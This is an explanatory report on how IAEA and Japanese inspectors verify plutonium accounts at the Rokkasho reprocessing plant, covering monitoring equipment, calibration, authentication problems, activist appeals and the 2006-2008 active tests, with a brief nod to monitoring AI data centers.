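# IAEA safeguards at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant: active testing, decades of delay, and lessons for monitoring AI data centers

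## What is the Rokkasho plant, and what do inspectors have to verify there?

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant is a chemical factory in Aomori Prefecture, at the northern end of Japan's main island. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) built it to dissolve 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year and separate the plutonium and uranium for use in new fuel. Construction began in 1993. The plant processed spent fuel in tests between 2006 and 2008 but has never entered full operation. JNFL has moved the completion date 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), and the current deadline is the end of March 2027.

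Separated plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards at Rokkasho to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards are separate from safety, which is about preventing accidents. Most of the monitoring equipment went in before the plant ran, and inspectors have had to keep it usable through the long wait since. Anyone who starts monitoring AI data centers before they open could face a similar problem.

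### The route from pool to product

Spent fuel arrives in shielded casks, and operators unload it under water into a storage pool. The pool holds 3,000 tonnes and was almost full in late 2023, according to Tatsujiro Suzuki in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga*. Inspectors can count the fuel item by item at this stage because each assembly is a solid object with a number on it. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes twelve cameras above the pool, six more under water, and detectors in the unloading canals that register neutrons and gamma rays as each assembly passes. Discarded reactor hardware gives off gamma rays but no neutrons, so inspectors need both signals to tell fuel from scrap.

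A crane then tips the assembly and feeds it into a shearing machine, which chops it up inside a thick-walled cell. Detectors and cameras in the cell walls track the assembly until it reaches the blade, after which inspectors can no longer count it as an item.

The pieces drop into nitric acid, which dissolves the fuel and leaves behind fragments of its metal tubing, called hulls. A little plutonium leaves with the hulls, and inspectors measure it indirectly. Their instruments count neutrons from curium-244, which also forms in the reactor, and inspectors then calculate the amount of plutonium from the ratio of plutonium to curium in the dissolved fuel. Ehinger and Johnson acknowledge that the method's weak point is its assumption that the ratio in the hulls is similar to the ratio in the solution.

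The solution goes next to the input accountability tank, where its plutonium is first measured with high accuracy. Until then, the figure for the plutonium in the fuel is one that the reactor's operator calculated. Air bubbles into the liquid through tubes that dip into the tank, and the pressure in the tubes gives the liquid's depth and density. A calibration done before the plant ran converts depth into volume. A laboratory measures the plutonium concentration in a sample, and multiplying it by the volume gives the amount of plutonium in the tank.

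The next step is chemical separation. In tall vessels called pulsed columns, an organic solvent extracts the uranium and plutonium from the acid and leaves the intensely radioactive fission products behind. Further steps separate the uranium from the plutonium. An evaporator concentrates the plutonium solution, and JNFL measures it again in an output accountancy tank. Nobody can directly measure how much plutonium the columns and the evaporator hold while they are running, which makes the plutonium harder to account for. JNFL built scale models of both to develop formulas for estimating the amount.

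In the last production step, JNFL mixes the plutonium solution with uranium and converts the mixture to a powder of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide (MOX). This happens in glove boxes fitted with 142 neutron detectors, which let inspectors estimate how much plutonium each box contains. The powder goes into cans, three to a canister, and from there inspectors can count items again. They weigh each canister, measure its plutonium, record its number with a camera and follow it into a store. The remaining uranium leaves as a separate oxide powder in bottles. (JNFL is also building a plant in Rokkasho to make the MOX powder into reactor fuel. That is a separate facility with its own delays.)

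Inspectors also have to check the waste, because someone could smuggle plutonium out in a waste drum. A furnace melts the most radioactive liquid waste into glass for storage and disposal, a process called vitrification. At the exit, one kind of detector responds to slow neutrons and another to fast ones. Water slows neutrons, so the ratio between the two readings shows whether a canister contains glass or liquid. Once the plutonium in the waste is "practically irretrievable", the IAEA can end safeguards on it.

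### Why a large plant is hard to check

Inspectors begin by calculating a material balance. They take the amount of nuclear material in an area at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never exactly zero, even when no material has been diverted, because every measurement has some error and some plutonium sits in pipes and pumps where instruments don't reach it.

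At Rokkasho the quantities make that difference hard to interpret. The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the amount from which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made, which for plutonium is 8 kg. Under JNFL's plan for the coming years, as summarized in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would recover 3.2 tonnes of plutonium from 400 tonnes of fuel in a year, or about one significant quantity per tonne of fuel. At its full capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year, it would separate roughly 6.4 tonnes of plutonium, or 800 significant quantities, and an error of an eighth of one percent in the annual total would be as large as one of them. The IAEA had little to prepare it for this scale. Its models were a German plant at Karlsruhe, which produced around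 300 kg of plutonium a year, and Japan's Tokai plant, which handled about 100 tonnes of fuel a year.

An annual balance might not reveal a loss until months after the plutonium had gone, so the IAEA also sets timeliness goals for detecting a diversion soon enough to act on it. To meet them, the operator and the inspectors use near-real-time accountancy, closing a balance every few days or weeks while the plant runs. Early reprocessing plants worked in short campaigns, and the operator could run the equipment down or wash it out in between, which made the inventory easier to take. A large plant in continuous operation has no such pauses, as Ehinger and Johnson observed in a second paper, *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (2010).

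Inspectors at Rokkasho have to take inventory of liquids at an agreed cut-off time while the liquids are moving. The sampling equipment makes this harder because it can draw from only a few vessels at once, too few for a statistically adequate random check at a monthly cut-off. The IAEA responded by checking the inventory about every ten days, with fewer samples each time, and setting the cut-off for a moment when most of the plutonium is in tanks it can measure.

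Once spent fuel has passed through the cells, radiation keeps people out, so inspectors cannot go in to check whether somebody has added a pipe. The IAEA examined the most important pipework before the cells closed. Ehinger and Johnson thought that inspectors could in theory check some of it again later, "although with great difficulty". In the meantime, inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras or sensors that something they have already verified has not changed. They use the same approach in the MOX store, where cameras and a second, independent set of radiation detectors and seals save them from measuring every canister again.

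### The installed monitoring system

An international forum of more than 50 specialists, funded largely by the Japanese government, worked on these problems from 1988 to 1992. It recognized that the available measurements would not be sensitive enough to detect in time the loss of one significant quantity from a plant this size. Better bookkeeping alone would not solve this. Johnson and Ehinger write that process monitoring therefore became the "center piece" of the approach at Rokkasho. Inspectors continuously follow the material from one end of the plant to the other to check whether JNFL is operating the plant as declared.

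Johnson and Ehinger count more than 50 safeguards measurement or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras at Rokkasho. Inspectors have high-accuracy pressure instruments, independent of JNFL's, on the twelve most important process vessels. For another 80 vessels, they receive a copy of the signal from JNFL's sensors. Software compares the volume that left one vessel with the volume that reached the next, checks each operation against a reference pattern, and raises an alarm when it finds a mismatch.

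Most of this is unattended monitoring, in which instruments record around the clock with no inspector present. Ehinger and Johnson give Rokkasho's distance from the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna as one reason for relying so heavily on such equipment. Unattended instruments are useful only if inspectors can authenticate the data, which means confirming that they came from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered, removed or replaced them. Seals, tamper-indicating enclosures and encryption help with this. Inspectors also guard against tampering with samples, which are blown through a network of tubes in small jugs at 20 meters a second. The inspectors' own detectors time each jug's trip, which makes it harder to swap one on the way.

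The IAEA and the Japanese inspectorate share most of the instruments, and JNFL also uses some of them. The two inspectorates also share an on-site laboratory, which analyzes their samples without the delay and cost of shipping them to Austria.

Process monitoring can partly make up for the weakness of the accounts. Johnson and Ehinger consider the tank sensors invaluable for following the flow of solution, but they concede that the sensors measure only volume and density, so someone still has to take a sample to find the plutonium concentration. Both papers date from a time when the plant had run only in tests, so their positive assessments rest on the design and commissioning, and no one has yet seen the system handle 800 tonnes in a year.

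### Operator, inspectorates and regulator

JNFL is owned by nine nuclear utilities and other companies in Japan's nuclear industry. It declares what material it holds and where the material has moved, and the inspectors verify the declaration. They normally withhold their own measurements until JNFL has made its declaration, because seeing them could influence what JNFL declares.

IAEA safeguards also build on a national system of accounting and control, and Japan has its own safeguards inspectorate. During construction and the tests, the Japan Safeguards Office, a government body, filled this role together with the Nuclear Material Control Center, a technical organization. Both worked with the IAEA to set up the on-site laboratory.

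At that time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and the Nuclear Safety Commission oversaw safety. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which became the safety regulator and has also taken over the state's safeguards work. As safety regulator, the NRA judges matters such as whether the buildings would withstand an earthquake, and JNFL cannot complete the plant without its approval. In its safeguards role, the NRA checks the plutonium accounts alongside the IAEA. The long review that JNFL is still going through is part of the NRA's safety role. It stems from new standards that took effect in 2013, according to JNFL's *六ヶ所再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた取組* (2026), a set of slides on the path to completion. JNFL's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026), a progress sheet dated 28 July, shows that the company was still preparing the documents for an amended application.

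Even if JNFL completes the plant on schedule, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects no plutonium from Rokkasho in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. JNFL plans the first recovery after completion for between October 2027 and March 2028.

### Four stages of commissioning

*Current status of active tests at Rokkasho reprocessing plant* describes the four stages in which JNFL brought the plant into use, each with a more demanding material than the last. Engineers first ran water and steam through the equipment to check that each piece worked, then used chemicals such as nitric acid. In the third stage they used depleted uranium, which let them test the shearing machine and the dissolver on metal-clad material without plutonium or fission products. The last stage, the active test, used spent fuel to test how the plant handled fission products and plutonium. This stage changed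 the inspectors' task because it put plutonium into the process for the first time.

The active test began on 31 March 2006, when JNFL moved a single assembly from its rack in the pool to a position in front of the shearing machine. *Active Tests at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, an article in the anti-nuclear group newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo, reports this and says JNFL started that day, the last of Japan's fiscal year, because doing so entitled it to 52.9 billion yen in reprocessing payments. The plan was to process 430 tonnes in five steps over 16 months. Formally, the test is still unfinished. Aomori Prefecture (2024) put it at about 96 percent complete at the end of July 2024, with construction of the main plant at about 99 percent.

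| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Construction starts | Suzuki |
| 1997 | First target date for completion | Suzuki |
| 2001 | Construction virtually complete | Nuke Info Tokyo |
| September 2002 | Chemical tests begin | Nuke Info Tokyo |
| December 2004 | Tests with depleted uranium begin | Nuke Info Tokyo |
| 31 March 2006 | Active test with spent fuel begins | *Current status of active tests at Rokkasho reprocessing plant* |
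| 2008 | Spent-fuel runs stop, after problems with vitrification | Suzuki |
| 2011 | Fukushima accident | Suzuki |
| 2013 | New safety standards take effect | JNFL |
| 2020 | JNFL obtains its permit under the new standards | JNFL |
| 29 August 2024 | JNFL moves completion to the fiscal year ending March 2027 | Aomori Prefecture |
| 28 July 2026 | Safety review and pre-use inspections still under way | JNFL |

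## What had to be ready before spent fuel entered the plant?

Until JNFL cut up its first spent fuel in 2006, inspectors could walk into the concrete cells and examine the pipes and tanks up close. Radiation would keep them out after that, so they had to finish every job that required entering a cell before the active test began.

The IAEA began working on Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction started, and set up a project office in 1991. In the early days of safeguards, a country had to submit design information only six months before a plant opened, so inspectors had to fit their equipment into a finished building. The IAEA saw the preliminary designs for Rokkasho much earlier, but Ehinger and Johnson write that the parties largely missed the opportunity this gave them. The IAEA had not yet decided how it would safeguard the plant, so it couldn't tell JNFL what it needed, and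 JNFL's contracts made the design very difficult to change. The project office also had five heads between 1991 and 2006.

### Checking the cells before they closed

Inspectors compare a plant with its drawings because an undeclared pipe could carry plutonium around the points where they measure it. At Rokkasho they couldn't check every relevant feature, so they ranked the features by importance. They checked some completely and only a small random sample of others.

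Some drawings are commercially sensitive, or would help someone else build a reprocessing plant. Ehinger and Johnson recommend leaving them at the plant under both IAEA and state seals. Inspectors can often confirm a sensitive feature indirectly, by watching a test or checking the equipment around it.

A check loses its value if somebody later changes the pipework, a real possibility in a plant still under construction. The IAEA tried hard to preserve continuity of knowledge between the first inspection and the closing of the cells, but "not always successfully", Ehinger and Johnson admit. As a further precaution, inspectors rechecked a random selection of in-cell features just before the cells were permanently closed.

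Random re-checking is better at deterring changes than at proving that there were none. Suppose inspectors look again at one pipe run in five. They will miss a single altered run four times out of five, but anyone planning to alter one can't know which runs they will choose. (The one in five is only an illustration, as Ehinger and Johnson give no figure for Rokkasho.)

The IAEA also asked the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for a way to record what inspectors had seen. The center developed a laser scanner that measures distances to the surrounding surfaces and builds a three-dimensional digital model of a room. Inspectors can take dimensions from the model or compare it with a later scan to see whether anything has moved. According to Johnson and Ehinger, the scanner still needed to be adapted in 2010 for use in areas of Rokkasho that were by then contaminated. The IAEA had a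 good record of those areas from before the active test, but no later scan to compare it with.

The technique works better where inspectors can return. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) describes its use since 2014 at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent fuel. Inspectors there scan each newly excavated section of tunnel with a high-precision instrument, then return with a mobile scanner to look for differences.

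### Calibrating the tanks

Inspectors also needed access to the cells for the tank calibration that lets them convert pressure readings into volumes. A tank's shape alone doesn't give its volume, because pipes and supports inside it take up space.

To calibrate a tank, engineers add liquid in steps from a smaller vessel whose volume they know precisely, and record the pressure after each step. They then fit an equation to the readings. At Rokkasho, they often set up this vessel inside the cell, beside the tank.

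JNFL had hundreds of vessels to calibrate. The IAEA went through the design information and judged slightly fewer than 100 of them relevant to safeguards. It then divided these into three groups:

| Importance of the vessel | What the inspectors did |
|---|---|
| Lower | Took JNFL's calibration data and derived their own equation from it |
| Higher | Witnessed at least one calibration run and recorded the data independently |
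| Highest | Fully inspected three calibration runs |

For the least important vessels, the IAEA's equation can only be as reliable as the data JNFL supplied. An inspector who witnesses a run and records the readings does not have to rely on JNFL's figures, and repeating the run shows how much the results vary. Three inspected runs for every vessel would have given the IAEA more certainty, but the work was already slow and took a lot of staff time.

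With this method, later calibrations also may not be directly comparable with the first. Once the cells are closed, engineers have to add the liquid from outside, through lines they did not necessarily use the first time. Johnson and Ehinger recommend installing permanent calibration equipment from the start, so that every calibration takes place under the same conditions.

### The fault in the input tank

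The first accurate plutonium figure comes from the input accountability tank. Before installing it, the Japanese side built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to study how the tank worked and how well they could measure its contents.

They still missed a major design flaw, which was discovered only when engineers commissioned the real tank without radioactive material. The tubes that carry air into the liquid had sheaths to hold them steady during mixing. Some of the air collected under the sheaths and distorted the pressure readings. Inspectors use those readings to calculate the liquid's volume, and a one percent error in volume produces a one percent error in the calculated amount of plutonium.

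The IAEA asked for a modification, and JNFL cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money. It is unclear why the copy had not exposed the flaw. Johnson and Ehinger still think that building the copy was worthwhile and that other plants should do the same. They also think the IAEA and the national authority should actively help verify the test results.

The repair was expensive, but workers could still reach the tank and cut metal out of it. If the flaw had been found a few months into the active test, they would have had to enter a contaminated cell to do the same job. The IAEA might then have had to accept poorer readings from the tank on which the rest of its accounts depend.

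### An inspection data system that came too late

Inspectors cannot compare hundreds of signals from around the plant by hand, so the IAEA developed a central information system for Rokkasho. It combines instrument readings, laboratory results and JNFL's declarations, which include schedules, operating information and quantities of material. Software can then search the data for discrepancies and alert inspectors when an instrument reports its own malfunction.

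Ehinger and Johnson write that the IAEA started on this system "much too late". JNFL had to change the format of its declarations and the way it transmitted them, and both changes were costly. The format and transmission mattered because near-real-time accountancy works only if JNFL can report its inventory almost immediately and the inspectors' software can read the report. Johnson and Ehinger say the operator, the state and the IAEA all learned that designing the data systems when the plant is nearly finished is "a costly and frustrating experience, with less than optimal results".

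### Retrofitting authentication

Sharing equipment led to another expensive repair. Ehinger and Johnson's inventory lists 18 installed hardware systems. Only one, a portable kit for checking bottles of uranium product, belongs to the IAEA alone. The IAEA uses the other 17 jointly with the Japanese inspectorate, and JNFL also uses five of these.

The international forum that advised on Rokkasho had recommended sharing equipment to save money and space, but sharing made authentication harder. The IAEA had to allow for the possibility that JNFL might supply false data, and that the state might use its knowledge of the equipment to help JNFL defeat the inspections.

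Most of the shared systems were designed with little or no authentication, and adding it later significantly raised their total cost. The measures include seals, encryption, protected cable routes, and software that signs data at the source or delays when JNFL and the state can see it. Inspectors can also test a cable, attach their own pressure gauge, or compare readings from neighboring tanks. If one tank appears to have lost 500 liters and the next appears to have gained only 400, the difference needs an explanation.

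The IAEA had planned to share JNFL's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums from the MOX area, but decided that authenticating it wasn't worth the cost. Instead, inspectors choose drums at random and measure them again with their own gamma-ray detector. Each measurement takes about 15 minutes, and the detector should be able to detect less than a gram of plutonium.

Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment itself. But in their second paper they explain that the IAEA cannot afford to equip a large reprocessing plant, and that there is not always room for two sets of instruments. Independent equipment seems to make most sense for critical measurements, such as those from the pressure instruments on the twelve most important vessels. Where the IAEA has to share equipment, designers can at least include authentication from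 the start and have a third party look for weaknesses before installation.

The people involved also remember the project as a success. *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL* (Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2016) credits close cooperation with making an agreed outcome possible. JNFL and IAEA staff helped write the paper, so they were judging their own work, but their account is compatible with the list of faults. JNFL lent the IAEA an expert in Vienna at no charge and did the work on the input tank when the IAEA asked.

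### What the uranium test could rehearse

During the uranium test, which ran from December 2004 to January 2006, JNFL's staff could still go in and repair what didn't work. The test was also useful to inspectors because much of their equipment does not depend on radiation. A pressure gauge responds to uranium solution as it would to dissolved spent fuel, and a sample jug travels through the same tubes.

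But without plutonium, fission products or curium, many of the radiation detectors had nothing realistic to measure. Inspectors could calibrate the neutron detectors on the MOX glove boxes only during the active test, when JNFL put known amounts of plutonium into the boxes. They also couldn't establish the curium-to-plutonium ratios they use for crates of low-level waste until that test. And they could not yet practice tracking neptunium, which forms in reactor fuel, through the process to check that JNFL was running the plant as declared.

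JNFL had a similar list of things it could not test. Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Rokkasho* (2006) lists the separation of fission products, the separation of plutonium from uranium, releases of radioactivity, and the treatment of liquid and solid waste. Problems with vitrifying the liquid waste halted the spent-fuel runs in 2008.

The first realistic test of all these functions also contaminated the plant. JNFL planned to make this step somewhat easier by starting with less radioactive fuel, which had produced less energy in the reactor and cooled for longer. But the active test would not cover the full range of fuel. The most heavily used fuel in the plan had produced 47,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne, while Japanese reactors could use fuel up to 55,000. JNFL intended to calculate the radioactive releases from such fuel by extrapolation, and the Citizens' Nuclear Information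 Center doubted that the results would be reliable. The complaint was about safety, but commissioning in general has the same limit, because a test only shows how the plant handles the material that went through it and its performance with other material has to be estimated.

### The appeals to the IAEA in early 2006

On 5 January 2006, as the uranium test was ending, the campaign groups Green Action, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center and Greenpeace Japan sent the IAEA their first appeal to intervene. In Green Action's *Petition urging IAEA Action* (2006), the groups pointed out that Japan had pledged to the IAEA in 1997 to hold no surplus plutonium. They expected the next stage, the active test, to separate 4 tonnes, or 500 significant quantities, on top of the 37 tonnes that Japan already held in Europe. No Japanese utility had permission to burn MOX fuel, and Japan would have no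 factory to make it from Rokkasho's plutonium until fiscal 2012 at the earliest. The groups wanted Japan to postpone the active test indefinitely and urged the IAEA's secretariat and Board of Governors to take "appropriate action" before it began.

The electric utilities published their plan for using the plutonium the next day. On 11 January, Green Action's director, Aileen Mioko Smith, sent the IAEA a critique of the plan on behalf of the three groups and repeated the request for action (Smith, 2006, *Letter to IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei concerning Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*). The Japan Atomic Energy Commission accepted the plan on 24 January. The groups responded on 3 February by asking the agency to tell Japan that it was "not appropriate to begin active tests at Rokkasho" (Green Action, 2006, *Letter to IAEA*).

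The IAEA does not appear to have replied in public. In their February letter, the groups mentioned both of their January appeals but no answer to either. According to The Japan Times' *Rokkasho tests break plutonium pledge, activists tell IAEA* (2006), some IAEA officials had privately expressed concern about what the plant would mean for proliferation. The agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, had proposed putting new reprocessing plants under international control. Japan's government said the proposal did not apply to Rokkasho because the plant already existed, although it had not yet operated.

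The groups were right that the utilities' plan was vague. They quoted the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's own 2003 policy, under which a plan should state how much plutonium the utilities would use, where, from when and for how long. They objected that none of the reactors in the plan had local approval for MOX fuel and that one, at Ohma, did not exist. The commission's *Appropriateness of the Purpose of Plutonium Utilization in "Plutonium Utilization Plans"* (2006) confirms that Ohma was still waiting for construction approval. The commission considered a yearly plan appropriate even if its details "have yet to be worked out", because the utilities would update it. The groups' objection that the plan listed no approximate start date looks overstated, because the commission understood that use would begin in fiscal 2012 or later.

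They were also right that the plutonium would go unused for years. The commission itself expected it to stay in storage at Rokkasho until the MOX fuel factory was ready, and JNFL is still building that factory in 2026.

The groups' forecast for the stockpile was much too high. They calculated that reprocessing at Rokkasho would add about 35 tonnes of surplus plutonium by 2012 and bring Japan's total to as much as 78 tonnes. They based this on JNFL's schedule, but JNFL stopped processing spent fuel in 2008.

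Whether Japan broke its pledge depends on the meaning of "surplus". The groups relied on the 1997 wording, which ruled out plutonium beyond what Japan's program required. The commission described the principle as not holding plutonium "for which the purpose of utilization is unspecified". By that standard, a utility only has to name a purpose, even if it has no reactor ready to use the material. The groups' reading seems closer to how an outsider would understand the word, since plutonium that nobody can use for at least six years is hard to describe as required.

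In their appeals, the groups argued that plutonium stocks "are a proliferation risk in themselves", whatever the government's intentions. None of the appeals questioned whether the inspectors were ready or their instruments good enough. The commission answered partly by pointing to safeguards, with government inspectors permanently at the site and the IAEA carrying out independent inspections. Japan's Permanent Mission to the International Organizations in Vienna still makes a similar case, citing the IAEA's recent conclusion that Japan's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. But inspectors check whether anyone has diverted plutonium and have no say over how much Japan separates, so even a complete accounting of the plutonium at Rokkasho would not resolve the groups' objection to the stockpile.

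## How did IAEA monitoring work during the active tests of 2006 to 2008?

The active test gave inspectors their first chance to use the whole monitoring system on real plutonium. Safeguards at the plant started on 31 March 2006, the day the test began, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a conference paper by staff of JNFL and the contractor Orano Federal Services. JNFL was still learning to run the plant and used the test to find faults, adjust the equipment and train its operators. Inspectors had to recognize a diversion in a plant where stops, repairs and changes of plan were routine.

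### The five steps

In steps 1 to 3, JNFL tested whether individual machines worked as designed. In steps 4 and 5, it planned to run the plant under nearly normal conditions to show that the plant could process 800 tonnes a year. The fuel came from pressurized-water reactors (PWRs) and boiling-water reactors (BWRs), and the plant has a separate process line for each, as Nuke Info Tokyo's *Step 3 of Active Tests Begins at Rokkasho* explains.

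| Step | Planned fuel | Planned duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 tonnes PWR | 2 months | 31 March to 26 June 2006 |
| 2 | 50 tonnes PWR, 10 tonnes BWR | 4 months | 12 August to 6 December 2006 |
| 3 | 20 tonnes PWR, 50 tonnes BWR | 5 months | Early 2007 to April 2007 |
| 4 | 110 tonnes PWR | 3 months | Began 31 August 2007 |
| 5 | 160 tonnes BWR | 3 months | Unfinished; spent-fuel runs stopped in 2008 |

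JNFL began with the easiest fuel to reprocess. Nuke Info Tokyo reported that about 16 of the 30 tonnes in step 1 had produced only 12,000 to 17,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne and had cooled for around 20 years. Even so, two contract workers came into contact with plutonium in JNFL's analytical laboratory, one in May and one in June. JNFL put off step 2 while it took measures to prevent a repeat. The laboratory also measures the plutonium concentrations that go into JNFL's accounts, so problems there could affect safeguards as well as safety.

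JNFL started cutting up fuel for step 2 on 18 August, and the next day something jammed the shearing machine. By the end of September it had cut up only six assemblies, about 3 tonnes. It restarted on 2 October and at times reached 4.8 tonnes a day, the maximum pace for full operation, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *First MOX Powder Produced at Rokkasho*. JNFL announced the first MOX powder on 16 November. In January 2007 JNFL told Aomori Prefecture that the equipment had performed as required in step 2. (Nuke Info Tokyo later gave 60 tonnes as the total for steps 1 and 2. That looks like the figure for step 2 alone, because by its own earlier reports JNFL had already cut up 80 tonnes by late October.)

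Step 3 ended in April 2007. That month it emerged that someone had covered up errors in the earthquake-resistance calculations for the shearing machine and some of the equipment that handles spent fuel, and the tests stopped. Sawai reports in *Active Tests Recommence at Rokkasho* that the reinforcement work took until 17 August and that JNFL started step 4 on 31 August, as soon as the governor and the mayor had announced their "understanding". The work probably gave inspectors more to check, since it altered equipment whose design they had already verified.

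In early 2008 JNFL reported that it had processed about 320 tonnes of fuel in steps 1 to 4. The original plan for those steps was 270 tonnes, so JNFL had presumably processed some fuel planned for later steps. It expected to reach 350 tonnes by the end of March and to have recovered about 2 tonnes of fissile plutonium. That is at least 250 significant quantities, and more by the IAEA's count, which includes all plutonium isotopes.

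### One batch, from the pool to the store

At most points along the route, JNFL declares a figure and the inspectors compare it with their own. The comparison proves more when the two sides measure separately.

JNFL declares which assemblies it has received in the pool and how much plutonium each contains, based on the reactor operator's calculation. Inspectors can't yet check the plutonium figure. Their detectors in the unloading canals, eight for neutrons and eight for gamma rays, confirm only that a spent-fuel assembly passed and in which direction. Inspectors compare the detector records with JNFL's list of receipts. The detectors form two redundant sets, so one can fail without leaving a gap, and the underwater cameras would show anyone trying to shield them.

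Inspectors also need the number of each assembly that goes to the shearing machine. They follow the assembly's movement with four instruments that reach through the cell walls, each with a camera, a neutron detector and a gamma-ray detector. But to read the number they depend on two of JNFL's own cameras on each line, which Ehinger and Johnson note are not authenticated. If JNFL supplied a false picture, the inspectors' instruments would still show that an assembly had gone to the shearing machine, but they might not show that it was the wrong one.

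JNFL and the inspectors both use neutrons to measure what is left in the hulls. JNFL's active method exposes the hulls to neutrons and detects how any remaining uranium or plutonium responds. The inspectors use a passive method, with three counters on each line that record the neutrons curium gives off without stimulation. If the ratio of curium to plutonium in the hulls differs from the ratio in the solution, the inspectors' result will be wrong, but JNFL's may still be right. Using both methods makes such an error easier to find, although Ehinger and Johnson describe the inspectors' result as only "semi-quantitative".

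At the input accountability tank, JNFL declares the volume of the solution and its plutonium concentration. Inspectors check the volume with their own pressure gauges, which connect to the same air tubes as JNFL's. Comparing the readings would reveal a fault in either gauge, but a fault in a tube could distort both readings. Inspectors guard against this by monitoring the air flow on the input and output tanks. Each side measures the concentration by analyzing a sample in its own laboratory.

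Inspectors can now check the reactor operator's figure for the first time, but a gap between the two figures doesn't necessarily mean that plutonium is missing. At Tokai, the IAEA found biases specific to each type of reactor, which points to errors in the reactor calculations. Poor control of material at the front of the plant can also cause a gap, for instance when staff change a filter or flush it backwards. The IAEA eventually adopted a method at Tokai that uses data from the fuel manufacturer and the reprocessing plant but not the reactor's figures.

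The solution then enters the columns, where inspectors have no direct measurement to compare with JNFL's estimate. They can only follow the solution using copies of the signals from JNFL's sensors, including neutron detectors on the extraction equipment. The next accurate measurement comes from the output tank, which inspectors check the same way as the input tank.

To make the MOX powder, JNFL mixes equal parts of plutonium and uranium solution. The United States insisted on this process at Tokai in 1977 to guard against proliferation, and Rokkasho uses essentially the same one. Inspectors still have to monitor the mixture. Nuke Info Tokyo points out that the IAEA classes MOX as a material that can be used in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation.

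In the MOX area, the 142 glove-box detectors are connected to 30 hubs, with up to eight detectors on each. A computer timestamps the data and calculates how much plutonium is in each box. Some plutonium isotopes give off far more neutrons than others, so the calculation also needs the proportions of each isotope, which the computer takes from the solution that fed the batch. JNFL uses the same detectors, so agreement between its figure and the inspectors' is weaker evidence here than at the tanks.

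The canister gets a more independent check. An inspectors' instrument weighs it empty and photographs its number. JNFL then loads it with three cans of powder and returns it to the instrument, which weighs it again to determine the weight of the contents. The instrument measures the plutonium by counting neutrons that arrive almost together, because certain plutonium isotopes split on their own and release several at once. Three gamma-ray detectors, one facing each can, check the isotopic composition that JNFL declares. Moisture in the powder can distort the neutron count, so the instrument has two rings of detectors that respond differently to slowed neutrons.

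If the canister's number, weight and plutonium content match the declaration, it can go into the store. Neutron counters and eight cameras cover the two routes to the store so that nobody can swap the canister on the way. Inspectors also have neutron detectors at the store's entrance hatch, unloading position and personnel door, and a metal seal on its back door.

### Checking the inventory while the plant runs

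A batch takes time to pass through the plant, so about every ten days inspectors also have to verify the plutonium still in the process. For each check, JNFL sets a cut-off time and, because the plant keeps running, records what each vessel contains at that moment. It then estimates what is in the pipes, pumps, columns and evaporators and declares the total. The inspectors have their own readings for the same moment and request samples from some of the vessels. They compare their results with JNFL's after they receive the declaration.

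Inspectors wait for JNFL's declaration, so slow bookkeeping delays the comparison. At Tokai, for example, the operator struggled to report on time because the plant was old and only partly digital, and its instruments could not send data directly to the accounting office.

A plant this size can process a lot of plutonium in the ten days between checks. If JNFL kept up the 4.8 tonnes a day that it reached at times in October 2006, it would cut up 48 tonnes of fuel in that time. At the plutonium yield JNFL now plans for, that is nearly 50 significant quantities. This is one reason inspectors rely on continuous monitoring between checks.

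### Why inspectors could not sample at random

Seven weeks into the test, *Nonproliferation Policy and Safeguards R&D Initiatives in Japan* (Naito, 2006), a presentation from the Nuclear Material Control Center, listed automated sampling among the main safeguards challenges at Rokkasho. The others were the plant's large throughput, its continuous processing and the limited access for inspectors.

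The plant has 23 sampling benches in six buildings, and each bench can serve up to 24 vessels. The system can therefore reach up to 552 sampling points, but only a few at a time, and staff have to program it in advance.

It is hard to measure an inventory accurately while solution is moving between tanks. Suppose inspectors sample one tank at noon and a second at two o'clock, and JNFL pumps solution from the first to the second at one. The inspectors could count the same plutonium twice. If JNFL pumped it the other way, they could miss it. The tank sensors help inspectors correct for such transfers, but they record only volume and density.

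It also weakens the surprise that makes random checks a deterrent. At Rokkasho, the inspectorates provide a sampling schedule and JNFL gives the command to send out the containers, so JNFL knows which sample was chosen before it leaves the tank. The usefulness of that knowledge to someone hiding a diversion would depend on how much notice JNFL gets, and Ehinger and Johnson say only that scheduling takes "significant advanced planning".

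JNFL planned the inventory procedure extensively and ran simulations, but the IAEA still could not take the simultaneous samples it needed. More frequent checks were a reasonable workaround, although three small checks spread over a month can't show where all the plutonium was at any one moment.

### Tracking the samples

Because there were few samples, it mattered more that each was genuine. Each sample travels in a jug, a plastic vial held under vacuum inside an outer cartridge. The inspectors' feeding machine sends an empty jug through the network of air-driven tubes to the bench for the chosen vessel. There, a needle pierces the vial's seal and the vacuum draws in the solution. The jug then returns through the tubes to the inspectors' on-site laboratory.

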